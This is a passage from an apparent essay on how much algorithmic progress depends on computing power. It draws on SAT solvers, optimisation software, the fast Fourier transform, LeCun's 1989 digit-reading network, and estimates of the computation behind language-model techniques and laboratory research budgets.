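Fichte and colleagues also tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had implemented several generations of SAT methods in a uniform style. His version of the early-1960s method, which tries values and backs up when it hits a contradiction, solved 6 problems on the 1999 computer and 4 on the 2019 server. His version with clause learning solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the server. Clause learning works out which earlier choices caused a contradiction and adds a condition that forbids that combination from then on. The older method did benefit from the new hardware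 when a second program simplified the problems first, solving 4 on the old computer and 45 on the server. Clause learning can be described in a few sentences, and a solver called Grasp already used it in 1996, so the inventors of clause learning had computers at most slightly better than the 1999 one.

### Hanson's puzzle

Grace looked for such comparisons in six areas: SAT, games (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems like Bixby's, and machine learning. She concluded that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as hardware. If one counts progress in doublings, a thousandfold gain from hardware would go with a 30-fold to thousandfold gain from algorithms. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the 50 to 100% estimate "with low confidence".

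She warns that people tend to report on problems where progress was fast, so she puts more trust in competitions whose organisers choose the problems in advance. In SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011, the best solving times for industrial and handmade problems fell by about 19% a year. Times improved by 24% a year on problems that had first taken more than 100 seconds, and by 9% on those that had taken less than a second. Claims of much larger gains mostly come from people looking back. According to one report that argued for large-scale simulation, hardware made simulations of magnetic materials a thousand times faster between 1970 and 1995, and algorithms made them a further ten million times faster.

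Hanson, who had an early draft of Grace's study, found it odd that algorithms and hardware had improved at similar rates. Hardware comes from huge companies with closely coordinated research, whereas he describes algorithms as the work of many small artisans who watch and copy each other. He thinks the most likely explanation is that better hardware drives progress in algorithms by letting people try more ideas. If so, governments should subsidise hardware research rather than algorithm research, because better algorithms will follow anyway, though a little later.

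### Did serial algorithms slow down?

Hanson predicted that serial algorithms would slow down along with serial hardware. Linear programming fits this prediction well. According to KDnuggets' *The Algorithm that Runs the World Can Now Run More of It* (2014), newer processors stopped speeding up the simplex method in 2004, and parallel versions of it were still slower than the best serial ones. Bixby likewise sees little progress in linear-programming algorithms since 2004. The thousandfold gains he reported for both hardware and algorithms from 1987 to 2001 are equivalent to 64% a year each. The gains that Koch and colleagues measured over the next two decades are equivalent to 17% a year for hardware and 12% for algorithms.

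This is weaker support than it looks, because the slowdown had begun nine years before Hanson made his prediction. The slowdown may also have another cause. Bixby remarks that practitioners consider linear programming a solved problem, so people may have put less work into it. Or the best ideas may have run out.

Other evidence shows less of a slowdown. Bixby's figures for mixed-integer programs imply gains of about 90% a year from 1991 to 2007 and about 60% a year from 2009 to 2017, a much smaller drop than in hardware. These solvers can explore several branches in parallel, so Hanson might count them as support for his view, but many of the new methods that Koch and colleagues list also help on a single core. Fichte and colleagues tested only serial solvers, and there progress did not slow. On their 1999 computer, the best score rose from 73 problems with a 1996 solver to 84 with a 2008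 solver and 106 with a 2016 solver. Stockfish, too, gained more from software than from hardware between 2013 and 2021.

The reasoning behind the prediction also has a gap, because developers can test serial algorithms in parallel. A chess game is a serial process, but volunteers can run thousands of test games at once on different machines, and developers can test a serial solver on thousands of problems in the same way. If hardware helps mainly by letting people try more ideas, serial algorithms can keep improving on parallel machines. Hanson's alternative explanation is that people already knew better methods but had to wait for machines that could run them. This explanation predicts a slowdown more directly, because fewer such methods become usable once processors stop getting faster.

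### Algorithms found on paper

Some of the most valuable algorithms required no computation to find. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a recording of a chord, into the frequencies it contains. For N evenly spaced measurements x(0), x(1) and so on, the strength of frequency k is

X(k) = x(0) + x(1)ωᵏ + x(2)ω²ᵏ + … + x(N−1)ω⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾ᵏ,

where ω is the complex number e^(−2πi/N). There are N frequencies and each takes about N multiplications, so the direct method needs N² of them. For 1,024 measurements that makes 1,048,576.

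The fast Fourier transform avoids most of this work. Suppose E(k) is the transform of the even-numbered measurements alone and O(k) that of the odd-numbered ones. Then

X(k) = E(k) + ωᵏO(k) and X(k + N/2) = E(k) − ωᵏO(k).

Each product ωᵏO(k) is used for two frequencies, so combining the halves takes only N/2 multiplications. Each half can be split the same way, then each quarter, down to single measurements. With 1,024 measurements there are ten rounds of 512 multiplications, or 5,120 in all, which is 205 times fewer than the direct method needs. A slow home computer that manages 100 of these multiplications per second would finish in 51 seconds instead of nearly three hours. For about a million measurements, the reduction is 100,000-fold. The gain depends on scale, as with Bixby's solvers, but here we can calculate it without running either method.

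Carl Friedrich Gauss used this kind of splitting in about 1805, when he was fitting a curve through twelve positions of the asteroid Pallas. Treating twelve values as three groups of four reduces the multiplications from 144 to about 90, a welcome saving for someone doing them by hand. His account appeared only after his death and attracted little notice. James Cooley and John Tukey rediscovered the method and published it in 1965, by which time scientists had computers and long series of measurements to feed them. Hardware made the method important, much as in Hanson's alternative explanation, but Gauss had found it without any. (Some newer methods for multiplying matrices did come out of a computer search.)

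Gauss's case is not an isolated one. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) describes a survey in which Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT used 57 textbooks and more than 1,110 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families. A family is the set of algorithms for one problem. Sherry and Thompson compared the algorithms in each family by worst-case running time, the longest an algorithm can take to finish. On large problems, 43% of the families improved at least as fast as hardware did under Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In 14% of the families, algorithms improved far faster than hardware.

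The biggest gains came when somebody replaced an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one. With 50 items, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10¹⁵ steps, while one that takes n³ needs 125,000. Mathematicians establish these running times by proof, so the survey is good evidence that reasoning alone can save enormous amounts of computation. But it covers problems textbook writers consider important, and even among those, most families improved more slowly than hardware.

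Sherry and Thompson found that progress came in large, rare steps, with only a couple of improvements in a typical algorithm family. Grace found mostly small improvements that added up to a fairly smooth curve. The two results are compatible because Grace measured the performance of actual programs, which also improve through tinkering that leaves the worst case unchanged.

### Proof and testing

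An algorithm with a better worst-case guarantee is not always faster in practice. In the worst case, the standard simplex method takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time. In Sherry and Thompson's terms this was the best kind of improvement, but Borndörfer and Grötschel write that the method was not a practical success. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 method, which moves through the inside of the solid defined by the problem's constraints rather than along its edges, also runs in polynomial time and was useful in practice. Programmers then improved the simplex method enough to keep up, which surprised experts.

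Part of that improvement came from the dual simplex method, which applies Dantzig's procedure to a second problem that has the same optimal value as the original. Mathematicians had known about the method since 1954. According to Borndörfer and Grötschel, people were surprised to find in the mid-1990s that it was faster in practice, partly thanks to a better rule for choosing the next corner. They discovered this by running programs on real problems, since no theorem implied it.

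Mixed-integer solvers have a similar history. A cutting plane is an extra constraint that removes fractional answers without removing any whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory published algorithms based on such cuts in the late 1950s, and others proved many more results about them in the 1970s and 1980s, but commercial solvers made little use of them until 1998. Bixby describes the jump in CPLEX's speed that year as mining a theoretical backlog. The proofs guaranteed that the cuts were valid, but developers needed tests to learn which cuts save time and on which problems. The many small tricks in a modern solver also need testing, because they interact. As Koch and colleagues explain, one step that removes some variables may allow another step to remove more, while a trick that looks valuable may duplicate what other parts already do.

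Such testing can take a lot of computation. Bixby's comparison used 1,852 mixed-integer problems with a limit of 30,000 seconds each. The 1991 version failed on 85% of them, and if all those runs went to the limit, testing that one version took a year and a half of processor time. A software company could spread this over a few dozen machines, but an individual with one computer would have had to use fewer or easier problems.

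SAT solvers take less computation to test than chess programs. A full round of Fichte and colleagues' 200 problems takes at most 50 hours on the 1999 computer, so its owner could have tried about 175 versions of a solver in a year. A chess programmer needs tens of thousands of games to detect a two-point improvement, but a single round of SAT problems is enough to show the benefit of clause learning, which raised the number that Knuth's programs solved on that computer from 6 to 31. Someone with a home computer of the time could have found clause learning, the largest single idea in modern solvers, though the solvers' finer settings might have taken much longer to find this way.

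## Early neural networks: ideas that waited for faster computers

Unlike an improved SAT solver, which can be run straight away, an improved neural network has to be trained first. In 1989 this took days even for a tiny network. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described one that read handwritten digits from American mail. The team trained it by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's errors and then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce those errors. People still train networks this way, so we can apply what they have learned since to the 1989 network and see how much it improves.

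### A digit reader from 1989

The network received each digit as a square of 16 by 16 grey pixels. Its first layer had 12 detectors, each detecting one feature, such as the edge of a stroke, in patches of 5 by 5 pixels. A feature can appear anywhere in the image, so each detector applied the same 25 weights at 64 positions. Because of this sharing, the network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 parameters. Researchers call a network that shares weights in this way convolutional.

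LeCun and colleagues trained a network on 7,291 digits, going through them 23 times. This took three days on a Sun-4/260, a workstation that cost far more than a home computer. The network misread 102 of 2,007 new digits, or 5%. If each connection takes two operations to read a digit and six to learn from one, training took about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, or about 250,000 per second.

The finished network read 10 to 12 digits per second on a PC with an add-on board for signal processing. Without the board, a digit would have taken half a second at the Sun's training speed. An ordinary home computer might have needed a few seconds.

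Most of the design came from reasoning about images, but LeCun and colleagues also tested some alternatives, including networks with fewer detectors, which did worse, and one without shared weights, which misread 8.1% of the new digits. They considered three days of training short. Alex Waibel's speech network, with about 18,000 connections, had taken 18 days to train on an Alliant mini-supercomputer. Slow hardware was only part of the reason. Speech researchers later improved the training procedure for a simpler network, which told three consonants apart, and cut its training time on an Alliant from two days to one minute.

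### The same network with 33 years of hindsight

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2022), in *Deep Neural Nets*, rebuilt the digit reader and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster than the Sun workstation. He then added modern techniques one after another without changing the size of the network or the number of training digits. The last column below shows how long his training passes would have taken on the Sun.

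| Version | Passes | Errors in 2,007 digits | Time on the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 design | 23 | 82 | 3 days |
| Cross-entropy, a different measure of error | 23 | 87 | 3 days |
| Also AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters | 23 | 72 | 3 days |
| Also training digits shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 | 8 days |
| Also dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 32 | 10 days |

Karpathy's changes to LeCun's network cut errors by about 60%, and the finished network took no longer to read a digit. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, describe this as a gain without additional compute. That is true of run-time compute, but training took about three and a half times as many passes through the data. Still, anyone with LeCun's workstation and a list of the changes could have trained the better network in under two weeks.

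The gain on the actual zip codes would probably have been smaller. Karpathy couldn't find the original digits, so he shrank images from MNIST, a later and larger collection. Some errors on the original digits had little to do with learning. In a companion paper on a similar network, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), LeCun's group blamed about half of them on faulty separation of neighbouring digits and another quarter on wrong labels in the test set, which no training technique can fix.

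After adding dropout and rectified linear units, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. A miniature vision transformer, a newer type of network, did worse than a convolutional network of the same size. More data still helped, though. With 50,000 training digits and 100 passes, the 1989 design made 54 errors, or 24 with the modern techniques. Labelling those digits would have cost money, and training the 1989 design on them would have taken the Sun 89 days. Karpathy concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to improve the system further.

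### Would anyone in 1989 have noticed?

Karpathy knew which changes to try, but his results show how hard it would have been for a researcher in 1989 to recognise them as good. Although researchers had proposed cross-entropy for neural networks in the late 1980s, it raised the number of errors from 82 to 87 in Karpathy's test. He also tried rectified linear units alone in the original network and found no substantial gain. Someone testing one change at a time might have discarded both.

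Chance makes this harder, because if a network makes about 80 errors on 2,007 digits, luck alone moves the count by about nine in either direction on a new set. The drop from 87 to 72 errors and the last one, from 43 to 32, could both be luck. Comparing both versions on the same digits removes some of this noise, but the random starting weights add more. Only the shifted digits made a difference large enough to stand out by itself. LeCun's colleagues at AT&T became uncomfortable with this uncertainty when their own error counts fell to about 60.

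The remedy is to test combinations, preferably several times each. Five changes can be combined in 32 ways, which at ten days each would have taken the Sun workstation most of a year. Karpathy's laptop could run all 32 in under three hours. But this assumes somebody had already narrowed the list to five, and a realistic list would have included many ideas that don't work.

### Three techniques and their first convincing demonstrations

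A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Kunihiko Fukushima used this function in a network for analysing images in 1969. LeCun's network instead used an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Backpropagation multiplies the correction for an early layer by the slope of each later unit. If the typical slope is one half, the correction shrinks to an eighth after three layers and to about a thousandth after ten. A ReLU with a positive input avoids this problem because its slope is 1. The problem hardly arises in a network with three hidden layers, like LeCun's.

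Several groups, including LeCun's, showed between 2009 and 2011 that rectification helped with harder image tasks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton reported that a four-layer network with ReLUs reached the same training error six times faster than one with S-shaped units. Their experiments ran on graphics processors. The network had only four layers, so depth can't be the whole explanation. Karpathy compared errors at the end of training, which might not reveal a gain in speed.

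Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so that no unit can rely too much on particular others. This reduces overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning what they have in common. Researchers were already adding random noise to networks around 1990, but Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012, again using graphics processors. On MNIST's 10,000 test digits, it reduced a plain network's errors from 160 to about 110.

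Dropout can work without such hardware, since Karpathy's best version of the 1989 network uses it. But the Bell Labs group limited overfitting by using as few parameters as possible, which also suited slow computers. Dropout makes more sense for people with enough computing power to train a larger network than they need and to run extra training passes.

Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. Kaiming He and colleagues demonstrated their value in 2015. On a collection of small photographs, an ordinary network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the training examples, but with residual connections, deeper networks did better. They trained these networks on two graphics processors. Earlier researchers had also put shortcuts into small networks, but Karpathy remarks that residual connections matter only in much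 larger ones. Nobody could have used the Sun workstation to train a network deep enough to need them.

### What graphics processors changed

In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained plain, non-convolutional networks on MNIST with ordinary backpropagation. They used many more units, a constant supply of distorted digits, and a graphics card. Their best network had 12 million parameters and made 35 errors on 10,000 test digits, a record at the time. It trained for nearly five days. An ordinary processor, about 40 times slower at backpropagation, would have needed around six months. The method was about as old as LeCun's network, and researchers had mainly lacked hardware fast enough to use it this way.

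AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest, combined old and new ideas. It was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, with ReLUs, dropout and 60 million parameters. Contestants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. AlexNet was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Erdil and Besiroglu put its training at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about seven million times as much as LeCun's run. At the Sun's speed, training AlexNet would have taken 59,000 years.

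Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in five to six days on two GTX 580s, graphics cards that people bought for playing games. The machine was modest by the standards of 2012, though enormous by those of 1989. A full run took longer than LeCun's had, but the faster hardware let Krizhevsky try ideas on small photographs in hours and then test the best of them in a network large enough for the differences to matter.

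### How much computation later methods saved

Matching AlexNet's accuracy soon took much less computation. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained 15 later designs and recorded when in training each one matched it. By 2019 the best, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less computation. The factor would be 30 if AlexNet had stopped after 62 of its 90 training passes, when it had nearly reached its final accuracy. VGG-11 needed 38% more computation than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, though it became much more accurate with full training.

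The 44-fold reduction would cut the Sun's 59,000 years to a little over a thousand. A gaming PC that sustains 10¹³ FLOP/s would finish in under 20 minutes instead of 13 hours. Trained networks also came to need less computation when running. Hernandez and Brown found that a design called ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18 times less computation per picture. At the Sun's speed, AlexNet would take 1.7 hours to process a photograph and ShuffleNet about six minutes.

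These factors leave out most of the development compute because Hernandez and Brown counted only final training runs. They point out that architecture search, the automated testing of many designs, widens the gap between the final run and the total. EfficientNet, which came from such a search, accounts for only the last 1.8-fold of the saving, since a version of ShuffleNet had already reached 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown attribute much of the rest to ideas that take a few lines to state, including residual connections and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. They could not get ShuffleNet to learn at all without batch normalisation.

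A 44-fold saving in seven years means that the computation needed halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to published results and estimated nine months, with a range of 4 to 25. They also showed that such estimates depend heavily on the chosen accuracy. In their model, the halving time is 7.7 months for networks that get 60% of photographs right on the first guess, 5.4 months at 84%, and 0.67 months at 88%. The last figure implies a saving of about 250,000-fold per year, which means that the older methods could hardly have reached 88% with any amount of computation. The lower accuracies are the relevant ones for someone who wants a modest machine to do what a larger one already did.

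### Data, funding and the two explanations

LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, called the history of neural nets "inextricable from hardware", but the supply of training data also grew. AlexNet learned from 1.28 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, which did not exist before 2009. LeCun's colleagues found in the 1990s that they were short of training data too. Computation can make up for some missing data, as Cireşan's distorted digits did, but distorting 7,291 digits cannot produce photographs of a thousand kinds of object.

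Interest in neural networks had also collapsed. In the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, LeCun recalls that people mocked the field and that he stopped working on it from 1996 to 2002. In The Next Platform's *Deep Learning Pioneer Pushing GPU Neural Network Limits*, he also recalls that research centres such as Microsoft's trained networks 50 to 100 times faster on graphics processors in the early 2000s. If so, the necessary kind of hardware was available about a decade before AlexNet, and more people or money might have brought the breakthrough forward. But interest was low partly because networks had done little on the computers of the 1990s. Investment grew after the results improved. Hernandez and Brown cite a rise in private investment in AI start-ups from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, so the 44-fold saving also reflects a great deal of additional research.

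One explanation for the long wait is that researchers had the ideas but lacked the computing power to run them. This fits convolution and backpropagation, which LeCun's group already used in 1989, and Cireşan's record is the best evidence for it. The other explanation is that nobody could tell the good ideas from the bad without running them. This fits ReLUs, which existed for forty years before anyone showed convincingly that they were better, and it supports the writer Gwern Branwen's claim that algorithmic progress is computation in disguise. It also fits residual connections, because the failure they correct appears only in networks that were once too large to train.

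Dropout and the shifted digits fit neither explanation well. Both are short enough to guess, and a 1989 Sun workstation could have run them in about ten days. Confirming that dropout was an improvement would have taken repeated runs and more test digits, perhaps several months of the Sun's time, which a laboratory like AT&T's could have spared. An old machine could therefore have read digits considerably better without a large computer's help. Matching AlexNet at recognising photographs would have required heavy computation first, because AlexNet's parameters are the stored result of such computation. Even with the methods of 2019, the Sun would have needed about a thousand years to produce an equivalent set.

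## Language-model techniques: how much computation their discovery took

The estimate that a 1989 workstation could have confirmed the value of dropout in a few months relies on hindsight. For language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, there are better records of how much computation inventors used. Barnett catalogued 36 techniques from two of these models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation each technique's inventors used in their published experiments.

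### The published experiments

All 36 techniques concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Barnett included a technique only if the developers had adopted it, either in these two models or in three earlier ones that they built on. For each technique, he estimated the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it, including models used only for comparison, and added up the results. He also recorded the peak speed of the hardware for the 23 techniques where he could establish it.

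The last column below converts his totals into time on a gaming PC that sustains 10¹³ FLOP/s.

| Technique | Year | FLOP in published experiments | Peak speed of hardware (trillion FLOP/s) | Time on one gaming PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the basic design of nearly all language models | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | 46 days |
| ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training over many processors | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 | needs many processors |
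| FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the Transformer's main steps | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | 2 years |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for balancing model size against amount of text | 2022 | 10²³ | unknown | 330 years |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words at once | 2024 | 4 × 10²³ | unknown | 1,200 years |

The published experiments behind all 36 techniques used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4o, so the experiments took at most 15% as much computation as training that one model. The seven techniques that used the most computation account for nearly 80% of the total, and the 18 that used the least account for less than 0.2%.

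Nine techniques took negligible FLOP to discover. Eight of them do the same arithmetic as an older method, but faster or divided among more processors. Because the answers are identical, there is no need to train a whole model to check that it learns as well, and a few training steps are enough to measure the speed. The ninth is SentencePiece, a program that cuts text into the pieces a model processes. Most of the eight still required a great deal of hardware. ZeRO's inventors had the equivalent of about 50 H100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre processor of 2022, and the inventors of another method for dividing up the work had the equivalent of nearly 500. Someone with a single computer would have had little use for most of these methods.

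For the other 27 techniques, the computation in the published experiments grew 2.53-fold per year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold. A dollar buys only about 1.3 times more speed each year, so researchers were spending nearly twice as much on computation for each new technique as they had the year before. The later techniques may have been harder to find, but researchers may also have used more computation because they had bigger machines. Barnett finds that the teams with the fastest hardware tended to use the most computation.

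The training compute of notable models grew even faster, by 4.1-fold per year according to an estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues. At these rates, the compute used in published experiments fell about 30-fold relative to that used to train the models between 2017 and 2024.

### How many would fit under a limit

Barnett wanted to know whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by restricting computation. He found that about half of the techniques would have fitted under a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and about half under a limit of eight H100 GPUs. He concludes that such limits alone would probably not slow progress dramatically.

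These limits are generous for someone with a modest machine. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which the gaming PC would need over six years to perform. In one year, the PC could complete the published experiments for any one of eight techniques, including the Transformer and AdamW, the rule for adjusting parameters that Karpathy added to the 1989 digit reader. The half that meets the hardware limit is half of only the 23 techniques whose hardware is known. Ten of the remaining 13 took more than 10²² FLOP, so their inventors probably had more than eight processors. Many techniques that meet one limit fail the other, and by a count of Barnett's list, only about 14 of the 36 meet both.

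Barnett also counts each technique once, however much it helped, so half of the techniques may account for much more or much less than half of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that two changes could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the Transformer and the rebalancing of model size and training text that followed the Chinchilla experiments. Discovering the first took 46 days of gaming-PC time, and discovering the second took 330 years.

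Universities produced seven of the 36 techniques, and six of those took less than 10²¹ FLOP to discover. Academics usually have far less computing power than companies, so this suggests that people with small budgets can find techniques that large companies adopt. We can't tell from these figures how many valuable techniques such people missed.

### The Transformer on one graphics card

Before the Transformer, language networks usually read a text one word at a time and kept a running summary. A Transformer relates each word directly to the others through a step called attention, so it can process a whole passage at once during training. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. They trained all their models on one machine with eight P100s, data-centre processors with a peak of 10.6 trillion FLOP/s each.

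Processors rarely reach their peak speed in training. Suppose a gaming card of the 2020s has a peak of 40 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 25%, so that it sustains 10¹³ FLOP/s. The published experiments would then take

4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP ÷ 10¹³ FLOP/s = 4 million seconds, or 46 days.

At 50% utilisation they would take 23 days. A good gaming card of 2017 was about as fast as a single P100 and would have needed about six months at 25% utilisation, so an individual could have repeated every experiment in the Transformer paper at home. The Sun workstation that trained LeCun's digit reader would have needed five million years for the same experiments.

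Repeating the published experiments takes less computation than making the discovery did, because the inventors also tried things that failed. If the failures and preliminary tests took nine times as much computation as the published experiments, all the work would take 15 months on the 2020s card. If they took 99 times as much, it would take nearly 13 years. We can't tell from Barnett's method which figure is closer.

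The Transformer also builds on earlier inventions: residual connections, attention (from earlier translation networks) and byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into common pieces. Barnett's catalogue lists byte-pair encoding at 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about ten more days on the gaming PC. For residual connections, the experiments with small photographs ran on two graphics processors. Discovering all of these too would take longer than 46 days, but the earlier steps we have figures for did not take much computation.

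The published experiments may, however, have been bigger than necessary. Google's team wanted to set records in translation, which takes a much larger model than showing that the new design beats the old one. One commentator, who thinks small experiments usually suffice, estimates that the largest runs in such papers used about 10¹⁹ FLOP and guesses that the inventors first noticed the improvement in runs 5 to 100 times smaller. Runs that small would take between three hours and two days on the gaming PC.

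Somebody could plausibly have discovered the Transformer on a modest machine of its time, although probably not in 46 days. The owner of a 1990s home computer could have written down the design, but could not have trained a Transformer large enough to repeat Google's results.

### Testing a technique again

Barnett counts only the research that introduced a technique. Developers who want to use it in a large model often test it again, and his catalogue lists a few of these later tests separately. One concerns fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to complete a text with a gap in it. OpenAI's researchers used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP to develop it in 2022. Two years later, DeepSeek used more, 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, to check that it worked in its own models.

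Another example is rotary position embedding, a way of telling a model where each word is in the text. The original experiments took about 10²⁰ FLOP. Researchers at Meta later found that models handled long texts better if they increased one number in the formula. Their experiments took 10²² FLOP, a hundred times as much. Anybody could have guessed that number, and most of the computation went into testing whether the change helped, as with the settings of a chess engine.

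The catalogue also leaves out any techniques that companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret, along with everything after pretraining, such as training a model to follow instructions or reason step by step. Barnett notes that this later training used to take much less computation than pretraining, but its share is growing.

### What laboratories spend on experiments

Company accounts give some idea of what the papers leave out. Epoch AI broke down OpenAI's 2024 spending using press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. According to these reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on computation for training, $1.8 billion on running models for users, and $1 billion on research computation, which was a share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research bill for 2024 $2 billion. It then combined training and research into one total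 of $5 billion, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

To find how much of this went into final runs, Epoch AI estimated the cost of each model that OpenAI released or announced over about a year. The largest was GPT-4.5, which probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. Together, the final runs cost about $500 million, leaving $4.5 billion for everything else. These figures are rough because the investor documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection, and a different guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs would change the total.

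If an H100 costs $2 per hour and experiments achieve 10% of its peak speed, OpenAI's $4.5 billion would buy about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 500 times the total computation in Barnett's 36 entries. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI's spending also covered reasoning models, a video generator and data that other models produced, and most of Barnett's techniques came from outside OpenAI. Still, it suggests that published experiments are a tiny part of the computation the industry uses to search for better models.

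Smaller companies spend much less. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research computation in a year and Z.ai $216 million, about 3% and 4% of OpenAI's total. Both still spent most of the money on things other than final runs. In an article on how followers keep up with the leaders, Epoch AI takes this as evidence that copying does not eliminate the cost of experiments. The companies may also want to find techniques of their own. The amount of experimentation that produces a competitive model can vary at least 20-fold between companies, so it is hard to treat OpenAI's spending as a requirement.

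Spending has since risen sharply. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude, spent $8.95 billion on computation in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went into training, research and internal use. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation for all purposes, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's entire research and development budget, which normally includes salaries, grew from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. None of these figures separates experiments from final runs. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, one of the biggest unknowns in the field is how laboratories divide their research spending between people, data and experiments.

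### Many small runs or a few large ones

Gwern Branwen regards algorithmic progress as a product of computation, because he thinks good ideas are abundant and only computation can show which of them work. In his view, the computation used in the final runs is only a lower bound on the computation it took to discover an improvement. He therefore expects algorithmic progress to stall if computation stops growing.

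His critics agree that progress takes a lot of computation, but they say most of it goes into many small runs. Researchers usually try a change on a series of small models, plot how the error falls as computation increases, and extend the curve, so they have a good idea of what will happen before they use the change in a large run. If the critics are right, a ban on very large training runs would do little to slow algorithmic progress.

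Small runs are little help to the owner of one modest machine if thousands of them are needed. Stockfish's test games are short, but no single home computer could have played them all. But many people with modest machines can share small runs more easily than large ones, as Stockfish's volunteers share its test games, because each small run fits on one machine.

The critics have the stronger argument about the Transformer, because its inventors found it with at most 0.0001% of GPT-4o's computation. But the critics concede that this example may not be typical. Big improvements are easy to see in small experiments, so people tend to find them early and with little computation. The remaining improvements may be smaller or visible only in larger models.

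*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) takes a position closer to Gwern's. In its experiments, three techniques, including FlashAttention and rotary position embedding, helped small models, with compute-equivalent gains of up to 3.5. It classes the most valuable techniques as compute-dependent, meaning that their benefit depends on scale. However, critics point out that the experiments tested only one such technique, multi-query attention, which saves memory when a finished model generates text. The experiments measured how well models learned, which nobody expected multi-query attention to improve.

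The critics also argue, more generally, that a technique can be far more useful in large models and still be discovered with small ones, provided its benefit grows predictably. If a change saves 2% of the computation in a tiny model, 4% in one ten times larger and 8% in one ten times larger again, a researcher can expect larger savings in a very large model without having to train one. The strength of this argument depends on how often such trends continue.

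### How close to full scale?

Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained in an interview that some changes help small language models but hurt large ones. Researchers there tested ideas on increasingly large models, and many promising trends flattened out as the models grew. He thought a laboratory had to keep doing large runs, because otherwise it could spend years on improvements that would not carry over to bigger models.

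In 2020 OpenAI's researchers trained many fairly small models to work out scaling laws, and concluded that a developer with more computation should use most of it on a larger model and relatively little on more text. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, which included larger models, showed that the amount of text should grow as fast as the size of the model. By then several companies had trained models that were much too big for the amount of text they used.

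One participant in the debate guesses that companies usually test a new technique with at least a hundredth of the final run's computation before they trust it, though he has no inside knowledge. For GPT-4o, that would be at least 10²³ FLOP, or more than 300 years on the gaming PC. Only seven of Barnett's 36 techniques had published experiments that large, all of them from 2022 or later. So either developers trusted many techniques on much less evidence, or they ran larger tests and didn't publish them. The fill-in-the-middle example shows that developers sometimes run such tests, but not how often.

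Developers still use the Transformer, a technique from 2017, in models more than a hundred times larger than those it was first tested on. That would be surprising if test results never applied to models that much larger. Those who favour large tests reply that old techniques remain useful, but that each new one takes more computation to find.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily researchers can replace computation with thought. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, computing prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and used it to estimate the elasticity of substitution. This measures how strongly a company shifts from staff to computation when computation becomes cheaper relative to wages. A value above 1 means that one can largely replace the other.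 A value near 0 means that researchers need both in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses.

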